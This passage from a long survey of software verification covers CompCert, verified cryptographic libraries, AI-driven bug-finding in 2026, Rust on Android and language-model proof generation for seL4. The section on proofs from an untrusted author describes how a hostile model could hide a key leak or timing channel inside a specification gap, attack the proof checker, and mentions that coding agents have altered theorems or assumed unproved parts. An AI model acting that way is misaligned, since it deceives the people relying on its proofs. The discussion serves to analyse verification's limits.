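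Leroy put the effort behind CompCert at about 3 person-years and 42,000 lines of Coq, of which 14 percent defined the compiler's algorithms and 76 percent were proof. The figures grew with the compiler. Leroy gave 4 person-years and 50,000 lines in *Verifying a compiler* (2011), and Kästner, Barrho and colleagues gave 6 person-years and 100,000 lines in *CompCert* (2018). Six person-years is still well below the 20 spent on seL4's proof. CompCert's programmers wrote its proved parts in the proof assistant's own language, so they did not need a separate proof about handwritten C.

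### Random testing of proved and unproved compilers

Yang and colleagues built Csmith, which generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. If two outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong. The method works only if each program has a single correct output, so the generated programs had to avoid 191 kinds of behaviour that the C standard leaves undefined, and their output could not depend on 52 kinds that it leaves unspecified.

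Over three years, researchers reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers, including 79 in GCC and 202 in its main open-source rival, LLVM. Every compiler crashed during testing and also silently produced wrong code from a valid program. Some of these compilers were in routine use for safety-critical systems.

CompCert was one of the 11. Its first wrong result came from a function that tests whether −1 is at most a number that is either 0 or 1. The test should always succeed, but it failed in the compiled function. CompCert had apparently treated −1 as a huge unsigned number, the same error that broke the length check in the buffer example. This bug and five like it were in the unverified front end, which reads the C source. In response, Leroy's team extended the proof to cover more of the front end.

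Two further bugs arose because CompCert's formal specification of the PowerPC processor omitted the 16-bit limit on a number in an instruction. The compiler could therefore generate an instruction containing −44,432, which doesn't fit in 16 bits. The assembler, which processes CompCert's output, caught the mistake.

Csmith found many bugs in the middle stage of the other compilers, where the compiler rewrites a program to make it faster, but none in that stage of CompCert. By early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler tested in which Csmith could not find a bug that generated wrong code, even after about six years of processor time spent on testing.

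This is better evidence than the comparison of proved and unproved code in seL4, because all the compilers faced the same tests and the testers were outsiders who reported failures freely. It still isn't a controlled experiment, because CompCert performed fewer optimisations than GCC or LLVM and so had fewer places for such bugs. Csmith's programs also contained no floating-point numbers or recursion.

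The proof assistant, Coq, could also have bugs. Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, cite an estimate that people find one critical bug in Coq each year. They think it highly unlikely that such a bug has let a faulty optimisation into CompCert by accident, because the fault would also have had to escape code inspection and ordinary testing.

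### Who pays for a proved compiler

CompCert is free for research, and the German company AbsInt has sold it commercially since 2015. The best-documented customer is MTU, which makes diesel engines for the emergency generators of nuclear power stations. If the grid fails, these engines power the systems that control and cool the reactor.

MTU had been using a conventional compiler with a good record. New bugs still turned up occasionally, and engineers had to work out whether each one affected their software. Once the supplier stopped supporting that version, MTU could pay it to check whether bugs found in later versions were already present, or pay to qualify a newer compiler, but both options were expensive.

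MTU had switched off its old compiler's optimisations to limit the risk of compiler faults and keep the machine code traceable to the source. With CompCert, it could use optimisation again. Kästner and colleagues, who include Leroy and staff of MTU and AbsInt, report that the worst-case processor load fell by about 28 percent and the program's stack memory use by around 40 percent.

Users with no reason to avoid optimisation get slower code from CompCert than from GCC. In Leroy's tests, CompCert's code ran 12 percent slower than GCC's at its second optimisation level, though he warned that the test suite was too small for firm conclusions. AbsInt puts the gap at 20 percent against GCC's third level. *Simple, light, yet formally verified, global common subexpression elimination* (2021) reports that the slower code deters makers of less critical devices, and gives seL4 as an example. CompCert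 can therefore make code faster for a nuclear supplier but slower for a phone maker, because they would otherwise use different levels of optimisation.

Framatome, which builds reactor protection systems, also uses CompCert. Its engineers draw diagrams of standard blocks, a program turns the diagrams into C, and a second, independently written program checks every block and connection before CompCert compiles the C. Berard and Kreckel (2026), in *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform*, found that much of this C code's work is copying small groups of data, which CompCert handled badly. The part of the compiler that expanded each copy into instructions was unproved, so nobody wanted to add complicated optimisations to it. Working on an academic variant of CompCert, they wrote a proved replacement that can also use wider copying instructions, and added a validated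 step that merges neighbouring copies. The resulting compiler has less unproved code and produces faster programs.

CompCert took longer to reach aviation. According to the project's website, it was qualified in early 2026 for a computer on the ATR 42 and 72 airliners, 18 years after its first release. For the first time, a maker of critical flight software could claim certification credit for using a particular compiler. Aerospace Innovations' *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation* (2026) explains that such credit lets the applicant drop, reduce or automate some of the checks that aviation rules require. Even with the proof, qualification took what the website calls a "huge effort", which AbsInt carried out with guidance from Airbus.

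The Orange Book offered vendors a rating that few customers wanted, whereas CompCert's customers already had to show regulators that their compilers could be trusted. CompCert's proof replaces only part of that work. MTU still had to validate the preprocessor with a test suite and check the assembler and linker with a separate tool, because the proof doesn't cover them.

### Proved cryptographic code in browsers

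Researchers at INRIA, Microsoft Research and Carnegie Mellon University jointly developed the cryptographic library HACL*. They wrote its algorithms in F*, a programming language with a built-in proof system. They proved that the code is memory safe, meaning that it cannot read or write memory it has no right to, and that it computes what the mathematical definition of each algorithm requires. A tool then translates most of the F* code into C. Bhargavan (2026), in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, reports that 245,000 lines of F* produce 135,000 lines of C and assembly, and that Firefox and Linux use the generated code.

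Chrome's cryptographic library contains code from Fiat-Crypto, a program that generates code for elliptic-curve arithmetic. Much of the web's cryptography relies on elliptic curves, and each curve requires calculations modulo a particular large prime, such as 2^255 − 19 for the popular Curve25519. Dividing by the prime to find a remainder is slow, so programmers use a shortcut that depends on the prime's form.

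The shortcut is easier to see with the small prime 29, which is 2^5 − 3. Since 32 is 3 more than 29, every 32 in a number can be replaced by 3. To multiply 20 by 13 modulo 29:

1. The ordinary product is 260.
2. This is 8 × 32 + 4.
3. Replacing each 32 by 3 gives 8 × 3 + 4 = 28, which is the remainder.

The numbers h × 2^k + l and h × c + l leave the same remainder when divided by 2^k − c. One can prove this once for all values of k and c. For Curve25519, k is 255 and c is 19, so every 2^255 can be replaced with 19.

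A real program also has to split a 255-bit number into pieces that fit a 64-bit processor, for instance five pieces of 51 bits, and pass carries from one piece to the next. Programmers used to write this code by hand for each prime and processor type, and a typical bug is a carry forgotten in a rare case. A generator takes the prime and the word size, substitutes them into the general method, and simplifies the result to a list of additions and multiplications with precomputed constants. It also checks that no intermediate value can grow too large for its storage. The proof covers the generator, so a new curve doesn't need a new proof. The output can be fast because, like handwritten code, it is specialised to one prime.

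Users of these browsers pay nothing for the proofs and don't have to learn anything. They may not even notice the change, because a verified function takes the same inputs and returns the same outputs as the one it replaces. A browser maker can therefore replace its own arithmetic code without asking anybody, whereas switching to OAEP would have cut off older software. Developers can also start from each algorithm's public standard when writing the specification.

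To get this speed, however, browser makers normally compile the generated C with an unverified optimising compiler, whose bugs can then affect the proved code. Compilers can also reintroduce timing leaks. Bhargavan describes how they sometimes turn code written to take the same time for every secret into code that branches on the secret.

The method has not spread to whole libraries either. In slides for the OpenSSL Conference, Bhargavan wrote that each verified component takes many PhD-student-years of work, about 90 percent of it spent proving memory safety for C and assembly. He considered this too much effort for all of OpenSSL, the most widely used cryptographic library. Browser makers could adopt HACL* because public research institutes and a large company had already funded the proofs, and because the algorithms rarely change.

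### Bugs in libraries sold as verified

Bhargavan now works at Cryspen, a company whose libcrux library contains some of HACL*'s code and newer algorithms written in Rust, a memory-safe language. In February 2026, Nadim Kobeissi of the firm Symbolic Software published a critique of libcrux and a related library, hpke-rs. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) now lists 13 vulnerabilities that formal verification had missed.

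Nine of the bugs were in unverified code. One involved the order in which a computer stores the bytes of a number and caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. Another let a counter overflow, so a number meant to be used only once could repeat. A third was a missing check on incoming keys.

The other four errors were in the specifications and proofs. The specification of ML-KEM, the new standard for agreeing on keys, used a wrong constant to restore numbers that had been compressed to shorten messages. It also omitted a step that converts the result of a fast multiplication method back into ordinary form. One proof, about turning numbers into bytes, was false. For the signature scheme ML-DSA, a wrong specification of multiplication undermined further proofs because the developers had assumed parts of them as axioms.

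An axiom is a statement that the proof checker accepts without proof, and a bad one can make the rest of the proof worthless. In a simple example from Monniaux and Boulmé, a programmer means to assume that a non-negative integer is less than 10 but types "less than 0". No such integer exists, so the assumption is contradictory, and anything can be proved from a contradiction. The checker will then accept false theorems without reporting an error.

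Cryspen advertised libcrux as "formally verified" and offering "the highest level of assurance", according to Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026). Symbolic Software argued that customers whose messages fail to decrypt don't care whether the fault is in a supporting layer. In *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026), it also accused Cryspen of blocking its account and closing its proposed fixes.

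Bhargavan replied on 12 February. He admitted introducing one of the bugs, in code that never ran on the newer machines he used for testing. He said that not all of libcrux was verified, that its repository recorded which parts were, and that the library was still a pre-release. Cryspen had begun to rewrite its documentation to describe the guarantees more precisely. He wrote that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code. Kobeissi disputed this at least in part in a later revision, which listed four errors in specifications and proofs, although an error in a specification doesn't always mean that the running program is wrong.

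HACL* has a longer record. In nine years its developers twice found errors in the specifications. Users more often found bugs in the C stubs, short pieces of unproved code that connect the library to each type of machine. The three cases compare as follows:

| Software | Errors in unproved code | Errors in specifications or proofs |
|---|---|---|
| CompCert, tested by Yang and colleagues | 6 wrong-code bugs | 2 bugs from one missing limit |
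| HACL*, 2017–2026, by Bhargavan's account | More common than specification errors; no total given | 2 |
| libcrux and hpke-rs, by Kobeissi's count | 9 | 4 |

Most of HACL*'s reported bugs came from its stubs, which total 1,800 lines, just over 1 percent of the C and assembly. This is strong evidence that the proofs work where they apply. A careful buyer should spend most of the review on the unproved code, which is possible only if the seller clearly marks which code is proved. Kobeissi's case against Cryspen's advertising is therefore stronger than any case against proof itself.

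The translation between languages is harder to review. The tool hax converts libcrux's Rust code into F*, where the proofs are done, so a mistake in the conversion could mean the proof covers a slightly different program. Kobeissi's *Verification Facade* (2026) examined hax's 35 phases and reported several kinds of mismatch. Bhargavan had already listed hax among the things users must trust.

### Proofs that run with every change

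Cryspen's code changes often, so the company automatically runs its proofs alongside the ordinary tests on every proposed change. If a proof fails, the company rejects the change, and the programmer learns of the problem before customers receive the code.

Amazon also maintains a cryptographic library for its cloud business, and parts of it are formally verified. Kobeissi compared it with libcrux and found the same types of failure in both. He reports that the projects differ considerably in how they document their assumptions, run proofs on new code and tell users what the proofs cover.

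Amazon also applies automated proof to access policies, the rules its cloud customers write to control who may read or change their data. Suppose a company wants to admit only requests that come from its own network and carry a staff badge, but an employee types "or" instead of "and". Tests by staff in the office all succeed. A proof tool turns the policy into a logical formula, searches for any permitted request from outside the network, and finds one from somebody with a badge in a café. Finding none would have proved that the policy blocks every request from outside the network.

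The customer doesn't write or see a proof. The formula is small enough for a solver to handle automatically, and an ordinary administrator can state a specification such as "nobody outside our network can read this." Most public information about how well this works comes from Amazon, which sells the service. The tool can't check whether the company should have trusted everyone on its network.

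## Finding and patching bugs, and the spread of memory-safe languages

Formally verified code such as CompCert and HACL* makes up a tiny share of the software people run. Companies secure nearly all the rest by finding and fixing flaws, a method known as "penetrate and patch". The Air Force's panel judged this method probably futile in 1972, but it became standard anyway, mostly because of how people buy and sell software.

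### Why insecure software sold

Ross Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), argued that bad incentives cause at least as much insecurity as bad technology. One of his examples was disputed cash machine withdrawals. American banks had to prove the customer wrong, while in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries grew careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks had much less fraud, although they spent less on security.

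Software companies were in the same position as the British banks because their users bore most of the losses. They also had a strong reason to release products early. A program is more valuable to each user when many others use it, extra copies cost almost nothing to make, and switching to a rival is expensive. Such markets tend to end up with one dominant firm, so reaching customers first matters more than finishing the product. Anderson called the attitude "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" perfectly rational in these markets. He attributed the weak security of Windows 95 and 98 to a new platform's need to attract other companies to write programs for it, since compulsory security controls make their work harder.

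Customers might have paid extra for secure products if they could have recognised them. Anderson borrowed an example from the economist George Akerlof, in which 100 good used cars are worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones are worth $1,000. Buyers can't tell them apart, so they offer the average, $2,000. Nobody sells a good car at that price, so only bad cars remain and the price drops to $1,000. Similarly, a company that spends money on security its customers can't see will struggle to charge more for it.

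Financial Cryptography's *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010) objects that sellers are as ignorant as buyers. It cites a survey in which nearly all companies rated their security controls as equally effective, even though the number and cost of their incidents varied widely. If this is right, forcing sellers to disclose what they know would not help much, because somebody would first have to measure security.

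Independent evaluation is the usual remedy for a market like this. Anderson thought the Orange Book's one real virtue was that the government both did the evaluations and relied on the results. Under its international successor, the Common Criteria, vendors pay an evaluator of their choice, which he argued encourages them to look for a lenient one.

### Microsoft's change of practice

In January 2002, after a year of worms spreading through Microsoft's products, Bill Gates told his staff in a memo to put security ahead of new features. The company halted most work on Windows for several weeks to train its developers and review existing code. It then turned the lessons into a process called the Security Development Lifecycle, which it made mandatory for its more exposed products in 2004. Steven Lipner, who had helped lead Digital's VAX kernel project, was one of the people in charge.

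Under this process, developers list the likely threats to a product during design, avoid functions that often cause bugs, and run tools that look for common mistakes. They also fuzz any program that reads outside data, which means feeding it huge numbers of malformed inputs and watching for crashes. Security specialists review the product before release. Since October 2003, Microsoft has issued most of its patches on one fixed day each month so customers can plan for them.

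Microsoft also added mitigations, which make bugs harder to exploit without removing them. For example, Windows can mark memory that holds data so that the processor won't run it as code. Unlike a patch, a mitigation also works against bugs nobody has found, but it isn't robust in the sense used here because it doesn't rule out any class of attack. In 2019 Matt Miller, a Microsoft security engineer, reported that about 70 percent of the vulnerabilities the company fixed each year were memory errors, and that this share had hardly changed in more than a decade.

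Still, patching can do several things that proof can't. It works on existing code, including the tens of millions of lines in Windows that would be too expensive to verify. It also needs no specification, because people can usually recognise a crash or a stolen password as a failure without a written account of what the program should do. And it improves with experience, since engineers whose models leave out timing can still fix a timing leak once somebody reports it.

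Patching alone is enough where people can undo the damage. A bank can refund a fraudulent payment and then fix the program, but a hospital can't make patients' records secret again after a thief has published them. Patches also don't protect people who haven't installed them.

### Whether bugs run out

If a program had a limited supply of bugs, and repairs added few new ones, patching would eventually make it secure. Anderson used a simple model to show why nobody should count on this. Suppose a product has a million bugs, and a tester needs a billion hours on average to come across any particular one. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year will find

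1,000,000 × 1,000 / 1,000,000,000 = 1 bug a year.

A defender who does 10 million hours of testing a year finds 10,000 bugs, only 1 percent of the total, so the chance that the defender has found the attacker's bug is also 1 percent. Anderson's paper gives 100,000 bugs and 10 percent, but his own inputs produce the smaller figures, which strengthen his argument.

The model assumes that bugs are plentiful and that different testers find different ones. Early studies gave mixed evidence on whether bugs are plentiful. Rescorla, the TLS editor, looked at vulnerability records in 2004 and found no clear sign that the products he studied were running out of bugs. *Milk or Wine* (Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter, 2006) found that over seven and a half years, reports of vulnerabilities present from the start became less frequent in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The decline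 was slow, though, and the median lifetime of these vulnerabilities was at least 2.6 years.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model much better at finding bugs than earlier tools, and gave about 50 organisations early access to it through Project Glasswing. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, report that it found a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD and a 16-year-old one in FFmpeg, a video library that researchers had fuzzed heavily for years. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) adds that Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing the model, over ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had found two versions before.

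When bug reports about a program dwindle, it may only mean that current tools have found all the bugs they can. The decline that Ozment and Schechter found was real, but it covered only the bugs that people could find in the early 2000s.

Anderson's other assumption looks weaker now. Help Net Security's *Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules* (2026) describes new guidance from the Linux maintainers, who find that several researchers using AI tools tend to report the same bug, often on the same day. If attackers use similar tools, a defender will find far more than 1 percent of the bugs that attackers find. But attackers may also find each bug as soon as the defender does, and then safety depends on how fast someone can fix it. The Linux maintainers now fix such bugs in public because they think secrecy would protect nobody.

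### The flood of reports in 2026

Anthropic also used Mythos Preview and its other models to look for bugs in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and volunteers often maintain. By May it had scanned more than 1,000 projects. Outside security firms check some of the suspected bugs before the maintainers see them. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals on a dashboard, and Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by* (2026) gives earlier totals.

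| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate vulnerabilities | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

Maintainers had patched 6 percent of the reported bugs by May and 12 percent by November, but the number of reported bugs still unpatched grew from about 1,500 to about 4,500 over the same period. More than 31,000 candidates still awaited review by outside firms. Anthropic had sent 3,225 of the November reports to maintainers without an outside check, and says these may include false alarms.

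Reviewers confirmed 94 percent of the candidates they examined, but this figure includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix. The early reviews probably covered the more promising candidates, as the security company Echo has pointed out. The model was much worse at judging severity. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude called 91.5 percent high or critical, while the maintainers called 51.3 percent high or critical (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*).

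Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data about vulnerabilities and is the programme's most persistent critic. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes, rather than 629. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, attributes the gap to different definitions of a fix. The 217 are entries that Anthropic's public ledger marks as fixed, while the 629 include every reported bug for which maintainers have released a patch. The larger number better measures repair, but it is still only about an eighth of the bugs reported.

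VulnCheck also found that attackers had used only two of the 442 published vulnerabilities it credits to Anthropic. This is some evidence against the more alarming forecasts, but the details of most of these bugs are still secret, which makes them hard for attackers to use.

Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a data-transfer program with billions of installations. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) says that such reports are easy to generate and hard to process. Each one takes him hours or days to assess, but confirmed bugs are usually quick to fix. According to VulnCheck, the curl project decided that 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner were not vulnerabilities and that six were minor, and it had yet to assess the other nine. Since late October, the project has accepted low- and medium-severity reports only in public.

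Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain from language models in the long run. They compare the models to fuzzers, which defenders now rely on despite early fears that fuzzers would mainly help attackers. They expect developers to eventually use the models to find bugs before releasing code, but warn that the period before then may be rough.

Organisations that repair their own code already provide some support for this view. Anthropic says that business customers used one of its public models to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress in* (2026) reports that Chrome's developers fixed 1,072 bugs in June, and that their total for 2026 already exceeded that of the previous eight years combined. It adds that in one part of Linux, fixes had begun to outpace new bug reports. Torvalds, who leads the project,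 thought most other parts had not reached that point. Linux Stans' *Linux 7.4-rc2* notes that his announcement gave no counts.

Other evidence suggests that easy bug-finding is overwhelming the people who fix bugs. Published vulnerabilities in Linux have climbed to nearly 2,000 per release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release as AI bug hunters*, and maintainers describe themselves as "completely overwhelmed". Some open-source maintainers have asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. Bruce Schneier and David Lie worry about the software in medical devices, factories and regional banks in Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity*. The largest vendors received the Mythos model first, while an attacker who knows one of these neglected fields could use a similar model against it.

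Anthropic's largest claim is that its partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July (CNA, *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*). The figure comes from a survey of some of those partners, and outsiders can't check it.

On this evidence, cheap bug-finding helps defenders most where one organisation, such as a browser maker, owns the code, employs people who can judge the reports, and can install the updates itself. A volunteer project whose code runs in millions of devices that nobody updates meets none of these conditions, and the main effect for its users may be that more vulnerabilities are known but remain unpatched.

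By October, Anthropic itself was arguing that hunting for individual vulnerabilities scales poorly and never guarantees security. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* describes Anthropic's alternative of reducing the code that strangers can reach. After one such review, the developers of OpenSSH, a widely used program for remote access, put about a fifth of its code out of reach of people who have not logged in. This protects users even from undiscovered bugs in that code. Anderson had suggested in 2001 that shrinking the critical code was one way around his calculation. Another was a new compiler that removed a large class of bugs at once.

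### A compiler that rejects memory errors

Memory errors were the obvious class of bug to remove. The Android Open Source Project, which publishes the code of Google's phone operating system, attributes over 60 percent of Android's high-severity vulnerabilities to them. In C and C++, programmers must ensure that a program accesses only the memory it is allowed to use. Languages such as Java and Python do this for them, but they manage memory while the program runs, which sacrifices speed and control that an operating system often needs. Rust, first released in a stable version in 2015, does most of its memory-safety checking at compile time.

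Its central rule is that every piece of memory has exactly one owner, and the program releases the memory when the owner goes out of use. Take these three lines:

```
let a = String::from("hello");
let b = a;
println!("{a}");
```

The first line stores a word in memory that `a` owns. The second transfers ownership to `b`. The third tries to print the word through `a`, which no longer owns it, so the compiler rejects the program. In C, both variables could keep pointing to the same memory. If code then released that memory through `b`, `a` would point to memory that might already hold another user's data.

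The programmer can fix this by printing `b`, or by changing the second line to `let b = &a;`, which lends the word to `b` while `a` keeps it. The compiler allows either many references that can only read a piece of memory or a single reference that can change it, but not both at once. In the earlier buffer example, this rule also prevents one part of a program from changing the length n while another part is using it.

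Ownership alone doesn't prevent buffer overflows, so Rust also checks positions in a buffer against its length, usually while the program runs. If the buffer function received a 65-byte message and tried to copy all of it, the program would stop before writing past the end. An attacker could still crash the server this way, but could not take it over. Rust would not prevent the leaked receipt, because the old bytes in it came from inside the buffer, which the program was allowed to read.

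Memory safety is a much weaker guarantee than functional correctness, but it takes far less work to achieve. Nobody has to write a specification, because the requirement is the same for every program, and the compiler checks it at every build. Proving memory safety took up most of the proof work on cryptographic code in C, and Rust programmers get most of that safety from the compiler.

The guarantee has a gap because the compiler cannot check some operations, such as controlling hardware. Programmers have to put these in blocks marked "unsafe" and take responsibility for them. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found a memory error in the unsafe code of a virtual machine monitor written in a memory-safe language. As with the unproved stubs in HACL*, reviewers at least know which code to check. Users also have to trust the Rust compiler, which has no proof like CompCert's.

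### What happened on Android

Android is the best-documented large system to have adopted Rust. The Hacker News (2025) reports that memory-safety vulnerabilities in Android fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024. In 2025 they made up less than 20 percent of all Android vulnerabilities for the first time, according to *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025). Vander Stoep works on Android security at Google and published the figure about two months before the year ended.

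Android contained roughly 5 million lines of Rust by then, and its developers had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in them. They fixed it before release, and a protective feature of Android's memory allocator would have stopped anyone exploiting it. The rate was 0.2 potential vulnerabilities per million lines, compared with Google's historical figure of about 1,000 per million for C and C++.

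A rate based on a single bug is very uncertain, but even if the same code contained four more, the rate would be one per million lines, a thousand times lower than for C and C++. A more serious problem with the comparison is that the Rust code is younger, so people have had less time to find its bugs. That could explain some of the difference, but seems unlikely to explain all of it. About 4 percent of the Rust code is in unsafe blocks, and Vander Stoep says that even this part has had fewer bugs than would be expected in the same amount of C or C++.

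Google adopted Rust for security and was surprised to find that it also made development faster. Vander Stoep compared changes of similar size by Google's Android developers, many of whom write both Rust and C++. Rust changes needed about 20 percent fewer revisions than C++ changes and spent about 25 percent less time in code review. Among medium and large changes, developers had to roll back Rust code about a quarter as often. The comparison was not randomised, and some of Rust's advantage may come from C++ changes more often touching old, complicated code. Even so, the figures show no lasting slowdown from using Rust, so C in the earlier rule may be close to zero or even negative once developers have learned the language.

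Google got these results without rewriting Android, because vulnerabilities are concentrated in new code. Suppose new C++ code adds 100 memory errors each year, and people find and fix half of the errors present. The system settles at 200 errors, of which people find 100 a year. If developers then write all new code in Rust without rewriting the old code, people find 50 errors in the first year, 25 in the second, and about 6 in the fourth.

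Real systems change more slowly, but the mechanism is the same. Google kept adding C++ to Android throughout, and new Rust overtook new C++ only in 2025. In *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024), Vander Stoep and Alex Rebert estimated that five-year-old code has 3.4 to 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code. Rewriting old code would therefore have cost Google a great deal and removed relatively few bugs.

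That estimate predates Mythos Preview, and the old bugs in OpenBSD and FFmpeg suggest that mature code holds more errors than people had found. If so, the number of bugs found in old C and C++ code could rise again as the tools improve, even in a system whose new code is all in Rust. Google could respond by patching faster or by rewriting the most exposed old components. It has already replaced some of these components in Chrome, including the code that reads PNG images and web fonts.

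## Proofs written by language models

Language models that find bugs in old code can also write proofs about new code. People spent about 20 person-years proving seL4 correct and only about 2 designing and writing it, so a model that took over the proving would remove most of the labor of verification. Several groups tested parts of this in 2026. Their models could write many of the proofs, but the tests covered much less of the work of deciding what to prove, which verification also requires.

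### Proofs from an author nobody trusts

Finding a proof is hard, but a proof assistant can check one mechanically. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that this makes proof-writing one of the best uses for language models. If a model writes an invalid proof, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again.

*Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports on 7.77 million single proof steps that its system tried on 241 seL4 theorems it never proved. Isabelle rejected about 70 percent of the steps, most often because the model had cited a lemma that didn't exist. These mistakes wasted computing time, but none of them put a false theorem into the proof.

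The same reasoning applies to a malicious author. Suppose a model writes a program and its proof, and tries to hide a backdoor in the program that lets an outsider run any code on the machine. The outsider could then make the program do something its specification forbids. So the program doesn't meet its specification, and a sound checker will reject every attempted proof that it does, even if the specification never mentions backdoors.

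But a malicious author can still exploit whatever the specification leaves open. The specification for the earlier buffer function required it to change nothing outside the 64-byte buffer and to make the first n bytes equal the message. The author could write a function that copies a 5-byte message correctly and then fills the other 59 bytes with an encryption key from elsewhere in memory. The proof would be valid, but the user would learn the key when the server sends the buffer back as a receipt. If a further clause required the unused bytes to be zero, the author could still leak the key by making the function pause briefly whenever a bit of the key is 1, since the specification doesn't cover timing.

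A specification gap is therefore more dangerous when the programmer is hostile, because a hostile programmer can look for the most harmful program the specification allows, while an honest one would cause a leak only by accident.

A hostile author could also attack the checker. Kleppmann thinks it virtually impossible to get an invalid proof past a small checker that is itself verified. But proof assistants do have bugs. Monniaux and Boulmé thought a bug in Coq was unlikely to affect CompCert by accident, which gives less assurance if the author is a capable model searching for such a bug on purpose. Whoever accepts the proof must also check that the author hasn't changed the theorem or assumed part of it without proving it. Coding agents, which are language models that run tools and act on the results, have tried to do both.

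### Two experiments on seL4

seL4 is a convenient test because its proofs are public and contain tens of thousands of theorems. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, used them to train a model as part of a method they call AutoReal. They took existing seL4 proofs, paired about 200,000 steps with explanations of what each step achieves, and trained the model on the result. It has 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, so a company can run it on its own computers.

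The test used one file of theorems from each of the ten parts of the seL4 proof, and the human proofs of those theorems were kept out of the training data. The model had up to 256 tries at writing a complete proof of each theorem, and succeeded if Isabelle accepted one of them. It proved 341 of the 660 theorems, or 51.67 percent. With five tries per theorem, it proved 37 percent.

Zhang and colleagues compare this with an earlier best of 27.06 percent, though they concede that a direct comparison is difficult. The earlier figure came from GPT-4, a much older model, on 340 theorems that other researchers had selected by different rules. AutoReal's successes were also mostly easy ones. The 341 proofs have 670 steps in total, or about two each. The model proved only 13 of the 46 theorems about how the C code refines the executable specification.

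He and colleagues presented a different design at the OSDI systems conference in July 2026. Their system builds a proof one step at a time:

1. A small language model, trained on about 26,000 seL4 theorems, reads what remains to be proved and suggests 128 possible next steps.
2. Isabelle tries each one. If it rejects a step, simple rules substitute a lemma with a similar name or a different proof command, and Isabelle tries again.
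3. Other tools discard results that repeat earlier ones or that have a counterexample and so can't be proved.
4. The system continues from the most promising results.
5. If it gets stuck, it passes the best unfinished proofs to Sledgehammer, an older automatic prover that comes with Isabelle.

He and colleagues report that the system proved 2,167 theorems, or 77.6 percent of the total, though the 692 failures they list would put the rate closer to 76 percent. The reported rate is far higher than AutoReal's, but the two groups ran different tests.

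| | AutoReal | System of He and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Theorems | 660, from ten chosen files | About 2,800, mostly picked at random |
| Help | Definitions and lemmas from the human proof | Sledgehammer, which could search the project's library |
| Method | Whole proofs, up to 256 tries | One step at a time, with feedback from Isabelle |
| Proved | 51.67% | 77.6% |

Sledgehammer alone proved 40.3 percent of the theorems in the test by He and colleagues, so those theorems did not need a language model. Zhang and colleagues do not report Sledgehammer's success rate on their 660 theorems, so we can't tell which set was harder.

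The 77.6 percent also overstates how much work the system could save. The theorems it proved account for only 36.2 percent of the lines in the human proofs, because it did best on theorems with short proofs. When the human proof was longer than ten lines, the system succeeded about a fifth of the time.

He et al. estimate more favourably that the system saves 79.8 percent of the effort when it works with a person. They gave it the beginning of each human proof and measured how much it needed before it could finish alone. But their formula gives a one-line proof the same weight as a hundred-line one, and nearly all of the saving comes from theorems the system proved without help. Giving it the first half of every human proof raised its success rate only from 77.6 to 79.2 percent.

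### What the models did not have to invent

In both experiments, people had already written every theorem statement. For example, one seL4 theorem says that if the kernel has no dangling pointers (addresses of objects that no longer exist) before it swaps two capabilities, it has none afterwards. The human proof takes three short steps, but before anyone could write them, someone had to realise that the absence of dangling pointers was a useful invariant, define it precisely, and prove that other operations preserve it.

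Klein and colleagues needed about 80 invariants for the executable specification, and their design proof took almost 8 person-years. No model had to find these invariants in either experiment. Zhang and colleagues also supplied the lemmas that the human proof had used. In a smaller test on 105 theorems, the trained model proved 57 with those lemmas and 24 without them. These experiments therefore measure how well a model can fill in the steps after experts have organised the proof, and we can't infer from them how much of the original 20 person-years a model would have saved.

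The models also benefited from proofs that people had already written for the same kernel. *PROMISE* (Ahn, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) achieved large improvements without any training by searching seL4 for proofs that had passed through similar stages and showing fragments of them to an ordinary language model. A new project has no such existing proofs to search. Still, some evidence suggests that the skill transfers. He and colleagues' system proved between 55 and 65 percent of the theorems in three other Isabelle projects, and AutoReal's model proved 54 percent in three more, although these were also finished projects with human-written theorems.

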